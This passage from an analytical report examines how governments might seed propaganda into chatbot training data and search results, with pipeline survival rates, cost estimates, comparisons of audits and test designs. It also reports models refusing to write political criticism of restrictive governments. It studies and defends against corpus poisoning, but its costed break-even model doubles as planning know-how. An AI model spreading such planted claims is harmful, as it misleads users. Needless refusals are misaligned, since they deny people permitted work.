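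Developers also use more synthetic text than they once did, much of it web text that another model has rewritten. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting destroys gibberish triggers but preserves about two-thirds of planted claims about beliefs, so it is a better defence against backdoors than against propaganda. Text that a model writes from scratch reduces the share of web pages in the training data, but it can pass on whatever that model learned earlier.

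Archives licensed from publishers add text that competes with state material, and a ministry cannot simply post its own pages there. State material can still spread through ordinary commercial channels. In DFRLab's tests, a Meta model completed almost word for word a press release that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN had issued through a commercial distribution service. It is uncertain how much licensed and synthetic text dilutes state material overall.

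### From publication to a released model

Once a crawler has collected a page, the developer still has to train and release a model, which took about six months for JoyAI-LLM Flash and about a year for Olmo 3. Llama 3.1, the Meta model that DFRLab tested, took about seven months, from its knowledge cutoff in December 2023 to its release in July 2024. A page on an established site that crawlers visit every month would therefore reach users about 7 to 13 months after publication.

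Text on a new site usually takes longer to reach a model. Clock Tower X's sites began to appear in Common Crawl about four months after the firm signed its contract. The English-language Pravda site began publishing in 2023, but Common Crawl didn't start archiving its pages in large numbers until November 2024, at least ten months later. Training and release add another 6 to 12 months, so the total for a new site is roughly 10 to 22 months, or longer if crawlers skip it. Developers can shorten this delay by updating an existing model with fresh text, or lengthen it by reusing an old corpus.

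### How many pages survive, and at what cost

No public measurement covers the whole path from a government's own website to a training corpus, so an estimate has to combine measured rates with guesses. The low case below is a new network that republishes material in many languages, as Pravda does. The high case is a well-linked English site with original text.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
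| Pages a crawler collects | 2% | 50% |
| Text extracted | 72% | 95% |
| Kept after filters | 5.5% | 40% |
| Pages that survive | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,260 | 19%, or about 1 in 5 |
| Cost per published page | $0.01 | $20 |
| Cost per surviving page | about $13 | about $105 |

The collection rates are the weakest part of this estimate. DFRLab's 40,000 archived English pages equal about 1% of the 3.6 million articles the whole Pravda network is thought to publish in a year. The network's true rate is probably higher, because the 40,000 pages come from only one of its sites. The extraction and filter rates in the low case come from Graf and colleagues. Their filters would pass about 14% of English pages, since the language filter removes few of them, and the high case assumes that careful original writing passes at almost three times that rate. The costs per published page are guesses of one cent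 for machine-written or copied text, including hosting, and $20 for a page that an editor has checked.

As a rough check, about 500 of the 40,000 archived Pravda pages would remain at Olmo 3's overall odds of one in eighty, and about 3,900 would remain at Graf and colleagues' rates for English pages.

On these assumptions, 1,000 surviving pages would cost about $13,000 in the low case and $105,000 in the high case. Contractors' fees could make this much higher. The high case would cost $4.2 million at the roughly $800 per report that Israel may have paid for the Hanover Institute.

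A thousand 1,000-token pages of misinformation would make up about 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is larger, at about 6 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on misinformation's share of the corpus, a government would need 60 million tokens, or 60,000 surviving pages, to reach 0.001% of that mix. In the low case, it would have to publish 76 million pages, which is about 21 years of the Pravda network's estimated output and would cost roughly $760,000. In the high case, it would have to publish about 316,000 pages, at a cost of $6.3 million.

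The 250-document study suggests that the absolute number of documents matters more than their share, but only for a trigger that no other text contradicts. For a contested claim, Churina and colleagues' results suggest that the share of text on the subject matters more. A few hundred surviving pages might then be enough to change a model's answers about an obscure incident in a language with little text, while 60,000 might not change its answers about a war that millions of other pages describe.

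## Whether chatbot answers have changed

Audits of chatbot answers are an obvious place to look for signs that state-backed text is already changing what chatbots write. An auditor asks several chatbots a fixed set of questions and records their answers and the sites they cite. Published failure rates range from under 10% to about 70%, mostly because auditors chose different questions and defined failure differently. Nearly all of the chatbots could search the web during the test, so the results are much better evidence about retrieval than about training data. Of the five forecast questions, only question 5 depends on a change in answers.

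### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the most widely quoted audit in March 2025. Its staff asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and reached no clear conclusion in the rest.

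In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues object that NewsGuard's audit did not include its full set of prompts or its coding rules, relied on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of those 34 answers, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Only four of the 34 used the link to back up the claim, but about a third of the others presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

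NewsGuard later worked with the American broadcaster NPR on a test with a stricter definition of success. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so some of the other answers were muddled rather than plainly wrong. Meta AI, for example, repeated a report falsely attributed to the French magazine *Le Point* and gave no caution until the sixth paragraph.

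NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which most other auditors have not done. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates websites for disinformation risk. GDI asked only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, a French model, in 71% of 128. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Both models repeated the claim, but Mistral presented it as true, while Claude attributed it to Russia's defence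 ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts at the same question, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

The largest audit found one of the lowest rates of pro-Kremlin answers. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a system that automatically writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. The answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time, and less often still when the question came from ordinary news. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), separately measures how often models give the Kremlin's perspective without correcting it and how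 often they cite propaganda outlets. No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

### Which sources chatbots cite

A chatbot can cite a state outlet and still answer correctly, so citation audits measure something different from accuracy. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and loaded questions drew more such citations than neutral ones.

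The most detailed study of citations is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga (StratCom). It covers Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026 and analyses 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews to 54 questions, asked in three languages over ten weeks before and after the vote. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian.

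Classifying a source as "influenced" involves some judgement. The most cited source in this category was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers considered to follow Kremlin narratives. *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an account of the study by the Estonian blog Propastop, also gives the shares for sources that hostile states own outright, which were 17.8% in Russian, 6.6% in English and 1.4% in Latvian. The gap between languages remains large on this narrower count.

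The answers to checkable questions were mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, cited Russia's Central Election Commission on how Latvia's electoral system works, although Latvian officials publish the same information. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most used hostile state media identified them as such. These citations were far more common on contested subjects, appearing in as many as 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers.

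The Pravda network, the most often cited example of LLM grooming, accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and Russian state foundations supplied many more. This suggests that established institutions have an advantage in search that volume alone does not overcome.

### Why 70% and under 10% can both be right

| Audit | Source of the questions | What counted | Rate |
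|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the story | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NPR | Recent false stories from three states | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| GDI | Known data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
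| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | A Latvian election | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 4.0% in Latvian |

Part of the gap between GDI's 70% and Greene and Shapiro's figure arises because GDI also counts answers that repeat a claim but attribute, flag or contradict it. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28% of the time, and Mistral did so 48% of the time. Multiplying these shares by the overall repetition rates shows that about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's presented the claim as true. The other kinds of answer make up more than half of GDI's headline figure.

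The choice of questions probably explains most of what is left. Suppose a share *w* of an audit's questions falls into data voids, and chatbots fail on those at rate *v* and on ordinary questions at rate *o*. The headline rate is then:

headline = w × v + (1 − w) × o

The data in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* show how much the rate of Pravda links depends on the mix of prompts. Ten of the 13 prompts were narrow, and the 320 answers to them contained all 34 links, a rate of 10.6%. The three general prompts, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no links in 96 answers. The published figure of 8% is the rate across all 416 answers. With three narrow prompts and ten general ones, at the same rates for each type, the overall figure would have been about 2.5%.

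The effect is larger when chatbots do very badly on data voids. If they repeated a claim 70% of the time on void questions and 2% of the time on all others (the 2% is invented), the headline would depend almost entirely on the mix:

| Share of questions in data voids | Headline rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 2.7% |

Which rate matters depends on what a forecaster wants to know. GDI's rate is more relevant to a propagandist who wants to control the answer about one village, and Greene and Shapiro's to a typical reader following the war. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because companies don't publish how often people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies release this information in aggregate.

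The mix also matters for question 5, which requires a change of at least 10 percentage points. In the invented example, raising the share of void questions from 1% to 16% would produce a change of that size even if the chatbots stayed the same, so the question requires prompts fixed in advance.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations for chatbots' links to Russian sites. They argue that if the sites had successfully groomed the models, the links should appear across all kinds of prompts. The links appeared only for narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, which suggests that chatbots used the sites because they could find little else.

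This is good evidence against broad success by the network, but it doesn't measure any effect through training. Chatbots normally find the links they cite through search, so a model could have been trained on a lot of Pravda text without ever citing the network. The pattern is also consistent with deliberate targeting of search, which should work first where there is the least competition. Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's 2025 audit, argues in a Lawfare essay that propagandists deliberately exploit data voids. GDI says that adversaries can also create such gaps by inventing an event that no reliable outlet has reason to cover.

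Alyukov and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject, whereas a network aiming at voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This reply is persuasive about Pravda but weaker as a general argument, because a more selective operator could choose its gaps carefully. A data void also explains why a chatbot used a page, while grooming describes why somebody published it.

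Reputable publishers may also contribute by restricting access to their work. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points to paywalls as well as crawler blocks, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free.

Single audits rarely separate these explanations, but they predict different patterns over time:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
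|---|---|
| Models absorb state text in training | Answers shift when a model with a later training cutoff comes out, even with search off, and the shift outlasts the websites |
| Publishers target search | Citations rise within days or weeks of a publishing campaign and fall when search tools block the sites |
| Data voids | Failures are most common while a claim is new and decline as reliable coverage appears |
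| Reputable sites shut out crawlers | State media gain citations slowly, across many topics |

The Latvian study is the best test so far of the second prediction, because an election gives propagandists an obvious deadline. Exposure to hostile-state sources did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences they found came mainly from how AI assistants retrieve pages, and much less from coordinated interference. The gaps between products support this conclusion. Hostile-state sources appeared in 57.5% of Gemini's Russian answers and 16.8% of those from OpenAI's search service, although both could search the same web.

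However, the absence of a rise is only moderate evidence against a campaign. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped using Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet, which could have hidden an increase elsewhere. An operation might also have failed to get its pages into search results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposure would stay flat 60% of the time if there were a campaign and 90% of the time if there were none. The likelihood ratio would be 60/90, or 0.67, and a forecaster who initially gave a campaign a 30% chance would lower that to about 22%. The finding is almost no evidence about training, because its effects would take longer than ten weeks to appear.

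### Changes since 2025

Chatbot answers have changed since 2025, but the documented changes track product changes more closely than any growth in propaganda. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that by NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, chatbots had stopped declining to answer and had added web search. NewsGuard found that search improved some answers but made chatbots more likely to amplify falsehoods during breaking news. A data void would also produce this result, because the first pages about a breaking story are often the least reliable.

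The clearest reported deterioration is in Claude. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested its free version for NewsGuard in April 2026. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to prompts written in the style of typical users, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4% of comparable answers. If the true rate were still 4%, three or more such answers out of 20 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the 20 prompts covered only ten claims, and if Claude fails on one prompt, it is more likely to fail on another about the same claim.

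New training data is an unlikely cause. The claims all dated from January to April 2026, too recent to have reached a model through pretraining, given a lag of at least six months. Marchl and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have reduced the computing effort behind each answer as its user numbers grew, though the company has not confirmed this. Another explanation, from Marc Faddoul of the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, is that news stories exposing the Pravda network may link to its sites, which can lead search engines to rank them higher.

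Other results suggest improvement. On the benchmark in *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the best model released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 73.1 points, which would place it in the bottom third of models released in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 88.9. Better reasoning and safety training could raise scores even if training corpora contained more propaganda, so the higher scores do not show that the corpora are cleaner.

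The difference between NewsGuard's 48.2% of debunks in March 2025 and NPR's three-quarters in July 2026 isn't evidence of improvement, because the two tests used different stories, chatbots and scoring rules. Companies also react to published tests. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had been updated. An auditor who wants to measure a trend therefore needs to keep some prompts private, or a later test may measure only how well companies have fixed the published examples.

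### Separating training from retrieval

Links to state outlets in a chatbot's answers are almost no evidence of what is in its training data, because the chatbot may have found them through search. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data, but even a model like that could link to state outlets if it had search.

An answer without a link did not necessarily come from training either. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used. When GDI blocked 191 known sites, they almost disappeared from Claude's search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other). Training could explain this, as could other websites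 carrying the same claims, and 34 answers per condition are too few to detect a modest effect.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* comes closest to isolating the effect of training, though it concerns corrections rather than propaganda. It examined 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3% and left the reader unsure in 16%. They rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. They also echoed the specific wording of corrections published within their training windows, which suggests that they had learned from those corrections.

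The wording is better evidence of training than the 17-point gap. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other outlets also cover, so a model might reject those stories more often even without the fact-checks. The paper describes this part of its analysis as exploratory. If the finding is right, a small amount of text can change a model's answer on an obscure claim, and a false account probably could too when nobody has published a correction.

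A direct test of whether state text has changed a model's answers would compare two versions of the model with search switched off, one trained before a documented programme published its text and one trained after. Researchers would choose two sets of questions in advance, target questions about claims the programme promoted and control questions about similar claims it ignored. The control questions matter because a newer model usually differs in size and post-training as well as in its training data, and those differences could also change its answers.

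With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Search off | Earlier cutoff | Later cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target questions answered the programme's way | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Control questions answered in the equivalent way | 10% | 14% | +4 points |

The estimated effect is 15 minus 4, or 11 points, just above question 5's threshold. With 500 independent answers in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. The test needs many different claims, because asking 20 questions 25 times each would not provide 500 independent answers.

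Repeating the test with search on would show how much retrieval adds. A third set of questions, about claims first published after both cutoffs, would help check that search was off, because neither model should be able to give the details without it.

Even this design would not prove that the programme's text caused the change. The developer might have altered its post-training on the same subject, or independent outlets might have repeated the programme's claims. Researchers would need evidence linking the text to the model, such as a searchable corpus or a memorisation test. A developer could run a much cleaner experiment, at least at small scale, by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the programme's text. None of the main audits made either comparison, so they don't show whether any government has changed a major chatbot's answers through its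 training data.

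## Costs, benefits and alternatives for a government

A government considering whether to target training data has to decide without good evidence that it works. Rough arithmetic can still show when the spending might make sense and whether the money would do more elsewhere. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides political persuasion into two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to read the message.

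For an attempt to change chatbots' answers, the calculation looks like this:

net value = N × q × a × p × v − C − x × E

N is the number of adults who use chatbots in a language, q is the share of them who ask about the topic in a year, and a is the share of those who ask who get a different answer because of the programme. Of the people who read that different answer, p is the share whose opinion changes for more than a few weeks. Each changed opinion is worth v dollars to the government. C is the cost of production, x is the chance of exposure, and E is the damage exposure would do.

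### How many people ask

Chatbots have a very large audience, but most of their users don't get news from them. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, but only 13% get news from them. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), a July poll, found that 4% of Americans often get news from chatbots and another 15% sometimes do.

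The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across many countries use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call chatbots their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reports no rise in Britain or the United States.

Few chatbot conversations are about any one political subject. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public chat logs, using a broad category that included requests such as drafting a complaint to a public agency. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower category and found it in about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May 2026. The most useful figures for single subjects come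 from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, who ran their own chatbot for several months. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of those conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

These figures are shares of conversations, but the model requires a share of people as input. If the average user has 100 conversations a year and 0.7% of them concern a war, that is 0.7 conversations per user, most of them probably from a minority who ask repeatedly. A reasonable guess is that 10% of users ask about such a war at least once a year. About a quarter of American chatbot users get news from chatbots, so this guess implies that roughly two in five of them ask about the war.

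### How far an answer changes opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest effects on opinion. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Talking with the leading commercial models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 points for reading a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour.

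A government that plants text on the web gets, at best, a slanted answer that the user may only skim, which is weaker than a chatbot instructed to persuade. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Summaries that stressed benefits worked best on people who knew little about the topic. But participants had no choice about seeing the page, and the researchers measured their attitudes immediately after they read it.

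To test persuasion in everyday use, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a custom chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

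Two in five of the targeted participants never received the message, although the team had chosen a subject that offered many openings for it and added features to create more. Even those who received it barely changed their views. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received the message more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views did not change any more.

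The results suggest that a lasting effect of 2% to 6% is plausible for p. Being in the targeted group raised a participant's chance of hearing the argument by 51 percentage points, so a 1-point effect across the group implies about 2 points among those who heard it. For Xu and colleagues' summaries, applying the ratio from the open conversation (0.36 standard deviations for 21 points) gives an initial effect of about 15 points, or about 6 after a month if 40% of it lasts. The upper half of the range seems more likely for an unfamiliar subject, and the lower half for a war on which most people have already taken sides.

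### Two runs of the model

The English run uses the United States, where 49% of about 270 million adults, or roughly 130 million people, use chatbots. The other run uses a hypothetical language with 2 million adult speakers, 40% of whom use chatbots. The production costs are based on an assumed 60,000 surviving pages in English and 1,000 in the small language, at the higher estimate of about $105 a page. The value of a changed opinion is set at $100, Chen and colleagues' estimate of what an ordinary American campaign spends to persuade one voter.

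| | English | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 130 million | 800,000 |
| Ask about the topic in a year | 10% | 10% |
| Get a different answer | 1% | 20% |
| Change their opinion for longer than a few weeks | 2% | 4% |
| Opinions changed | 2,600 | 640 |
| Value at $100 each | $260,000 | $64,000 |
| Production cost | $6.3 million | $105,000 |
| Expected cost of exposure | $50,000 | $50,000 |
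| Net value | −$6.1 million | −$91,000 |
| Production cost per changed opinion | about $2,400 | about $160 |

The shares of people who get a different answer are guesses based on the experiments in which a false account succeeded only when it was much of the text on a subject. The exposure figure assumes a 50% chance of $100,000 in damage.

Both programmes lose money, but the English one loses far more per dollar spent. At the lower estimate of $13 a page, the small-language programme would roughly break even, but the English one would still lose more than half a million dollars. The small-language result depends on developers keeping text in that language, and some keep only English.

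Doubling any of the first five terms doubles the benefit, so the result depends most on the term with the widest plausible range, which is a, the change in the answer. The number of chatbot users is known to within a factor of about two, and the lasting effect on opinion to within a factor of about three. The estimated share of users who ask could be wrong by a factor of ten. But a training programme in English might change anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of answers, a factor of 100, and nobody has measured it. To break even, the English programme would have to change about 24% of answers. If the text stayed in later models and worked for three years, 8% would be enough.

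In the small-language run, the cost of exposure matters almost as much. A government that doesn't mind being exposed could make a modest gain with cheap pages, but one that would pay $200,000 to avoid a scandal would do better not to try.

The model's weakest assumption is that every reader is equally valuable. Some governments care less about the public than about a few thousand journalists, diplomats and legislative aides, many of whom use chatbots for research. The English programme would break even if each changed opinion were worth about $2,400, and a foreign ministry might well pay that to change the mind of a legislator's adviser.

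### The alternatives

| Method | Price | Speed | Deniability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | $13 to $105 per surviving page | About 7 to 22 months | High, because answers rarely reveal where a model learned something | Possibly years, if developers reuse the text |
| Retrieval | Perhaps $800 per report | Days or weeks | Lower, because answers often link to the site | Until search tools drop the site |
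| Exporting models | Billions of dollars, mostly for commercial reasons | Years to build, then immediate | Medium, because products need not name the model beneath them | As long as developers build on the model |
| Legal pressure | Little, for a state with a market that companies want | Probably weeks or months | Low for a law, high for a private request | As long as the state keeps its leverage |
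| Social media | About $100 per persuaded voter in US campaigns | Days | Medium, until a platform or journalist traces the accounts | Short, so the government has to keep paying |

**Retrieval** is cheaper and faster than training. A site that cost $100,000, perhaps the price of the Hanover Institute's reports, would break even in the English run by changing about 0.6% of answers. Retrieval can also override what a model learned in training. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues that a Swedish government agency funded, compares the Chinese model Kimi-K2-Thinking with and without web access. Without it, the model closely followed Beijing's line on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The online version gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. The company had also given the online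 version extra training, so web access may not explain the whole difference.

**Exporting a model** spares a government from having to get text past another developer's filters. Developers who adapted an existing model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, chose Alibaba's Qwen family 39% of the time in the first half of 2025. China's internet regulator reviews models before their public release in China, and companies have to submit at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that trigger an incomplete answer. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them foreign firms building on Chinese models, and found official Chinese guidance in all ten. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant, built its model on Qwen. When asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and one answer leaned towards "the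 official position of the Chinese government".

The tests were small, with three attempts at each question, and the pattern across languages is inconsistent. In an earlier test, the China Media Project asked a Qwen model whether negative foreign opinion of China was a security risk. The model gave the official line in English but fuller answers in Chinese and Danish, and the project suggested that English speakers might be a priority target. In *Guided Intelligence*, however, an older Qwen model listed criticisms of China's reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese but not in Thai or Hindi. These differences look more like the result of uneven training than of a plan for each audience.

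China is already paying for an AI industry, and its national AI investment fund alone holds 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Using its models to influence foreign users politically therefore costs it almost nothing extra. Few other governments could do the same, because it requires a model good enough for foreigners to choose.

Legal pressure may already affect Western models. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from American and Chinese companies to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% of those about other countries. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists the restrictive countries as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The Associated Press reported that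 Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Thailand's king (*AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, 2026).

The board could not determine the cause, which might be training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. It sent its requests from Australia, where Thai law has no force, so compliance with local law is an unlikely explanation. Developers may have taught models to be generally cautious where prosecutions are reported, in which case repressive governments benefit without having asked for anything. Such governments also benefit when models give opinions instead of refusing, because the models were more likely to advise against protesting if the government was restrictive, often citing safety and legal risks. But the models were also more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments,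 so a state that wants chatbots to argue its case still needs favourable text.

Democracies can also apply pressure. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) describes a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July against companies that train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Such a policy would give officials some say over what counts as a distortion.

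**Social media** remains the obvious way to reach many people quickly. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of people across 48 markets get news from social media and video networks, more than five times the share who get it from chatbots. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $74 per voter, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. But they conclude that ordinary methods are much easier to scale, because few people seek out political conversations with chatbots.

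Influencers are not cheap either. Ynetnews' *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* describes an Israeli contract with a possible budget of $250,000 a month. In its first phase, five or six influencers were each to publish 25 to 30 posts a month. If that phase used the full budget, each post cost about $1,400 to $2,000, roughly twice the likely price of a Hanover report. But the posts reach people directly, and the client can see the view counts.

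Targeting training data therefore makes most sense for a government that is patient, wants to hide its role and cares about a subject with little existing text. It also makes sense as a by-product of publishing for search, since a ministry's pages can enter a corpus at no extra cost.

### What might deter a government

Disclosure law has done little to deter Israel, whose payments to Clock Tower X grew after the contract became public under FARA. That law probably matters more to a government that needs secrecy, because an American firm that hides such a client risks prosecution. The law has little force over staff who work abroad. Readers may not notice the disclosure anyway. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 9% of people in 27 markets used chatbots for news, and only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

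Sanctions also seem to be a weak deterrent to operators already under them. The Social Design Agency was under American and European sanctions when it drew up its plan for AI platforms. Sanctions can still keep Western contractors and payment services away from a client, so they probably raise the price and lower the quality of the work more than they prevent it.

Blocklists work better, though mainly against retrieval. Even there, GDI saw little change in Claude's answers after blocking known sites. An operator can also move to a new domain, although it will start with no inbound links. A blocklist helps with training data only if developers apply it before training, and few are known to do so.

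Embarrassment can end a contract without ending the policy. Ynetnews relays American reports that Israel's $600,000 deal with SKDKnickerbocker ended after its exposure, when critics objected to the use of a hostage family's tragedy in paid advocacy. The firm said only that the work had concluded. Israel later hired Clock Tower X for ten times as much. The scandal may mainly have moved the work to a contractor more willing to defend it in public. Governments that depend on foreign goodwill probably have more to lose from exposure than governments already at odds with their audience.

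Developers have a commercial reason to resist all such campaigns. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment rated even the mildly slanted chatbot as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. A company that found a government's text affecting its model's answers would want to correct them. This makes a campaign less likely to succeed but does little to discourage a government from trying, because the company may never disclose what it found.

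### Why spending can grow without results

A contractor earns money by selling a campaign, whether or not the campaign changes anyone's mind. The contractor therefore takes less risk by promising activity, which it controls, than by promising results. Clock Tower X's contract requires 50 million impressions a month but sets no target for chatbot answers. The influencer contract sets targets for posts, and the Russian plan sets targets for pages and sessions.

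Officials would find it hard to check whether a contractor's work had changed chatbots' answers. Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so a contractor can show its client the most favourable screenshot. Companies also change their models and search tools for unrelated reasons, and a contractor can claim credit for any improvement that follows. Text on a new site may take 10 to 22 months to reach users through training. By then the contract has usually ended, and the official may have changed jobs.

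Changes in public opinion are even harder to measure. Velez and colleagues assigned the slanted chatbot at random and had 2,566 people in their main comparison, but their 1-point estimate on the yes-or-no question had a margin of error of almost 3 points either way. The same design would have needed about 37,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of that size. A foreign ministry cannot randomly choose which Americans see its text, so it would struggle to detect such an effect at any sample size. The Washington Examiner reported that Israel's contractor is judged by "sentiment movement", but events in a war can move sentiment far more than any website.

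Political demand for action also sustains spending. According to Ynetnews, Israel set aside 545 million shekels, about $145 million, for public diplomacy in 2025, and Benjamin Netanyahu told influencers that social media was now the most important weapon. An official with a large budget and a worried prime minister has good reason to buy the newest service. Renewing a programme is also easier than stopping it, because officials can justify renewal with a report of large numbers but would have to admit failure to stop.

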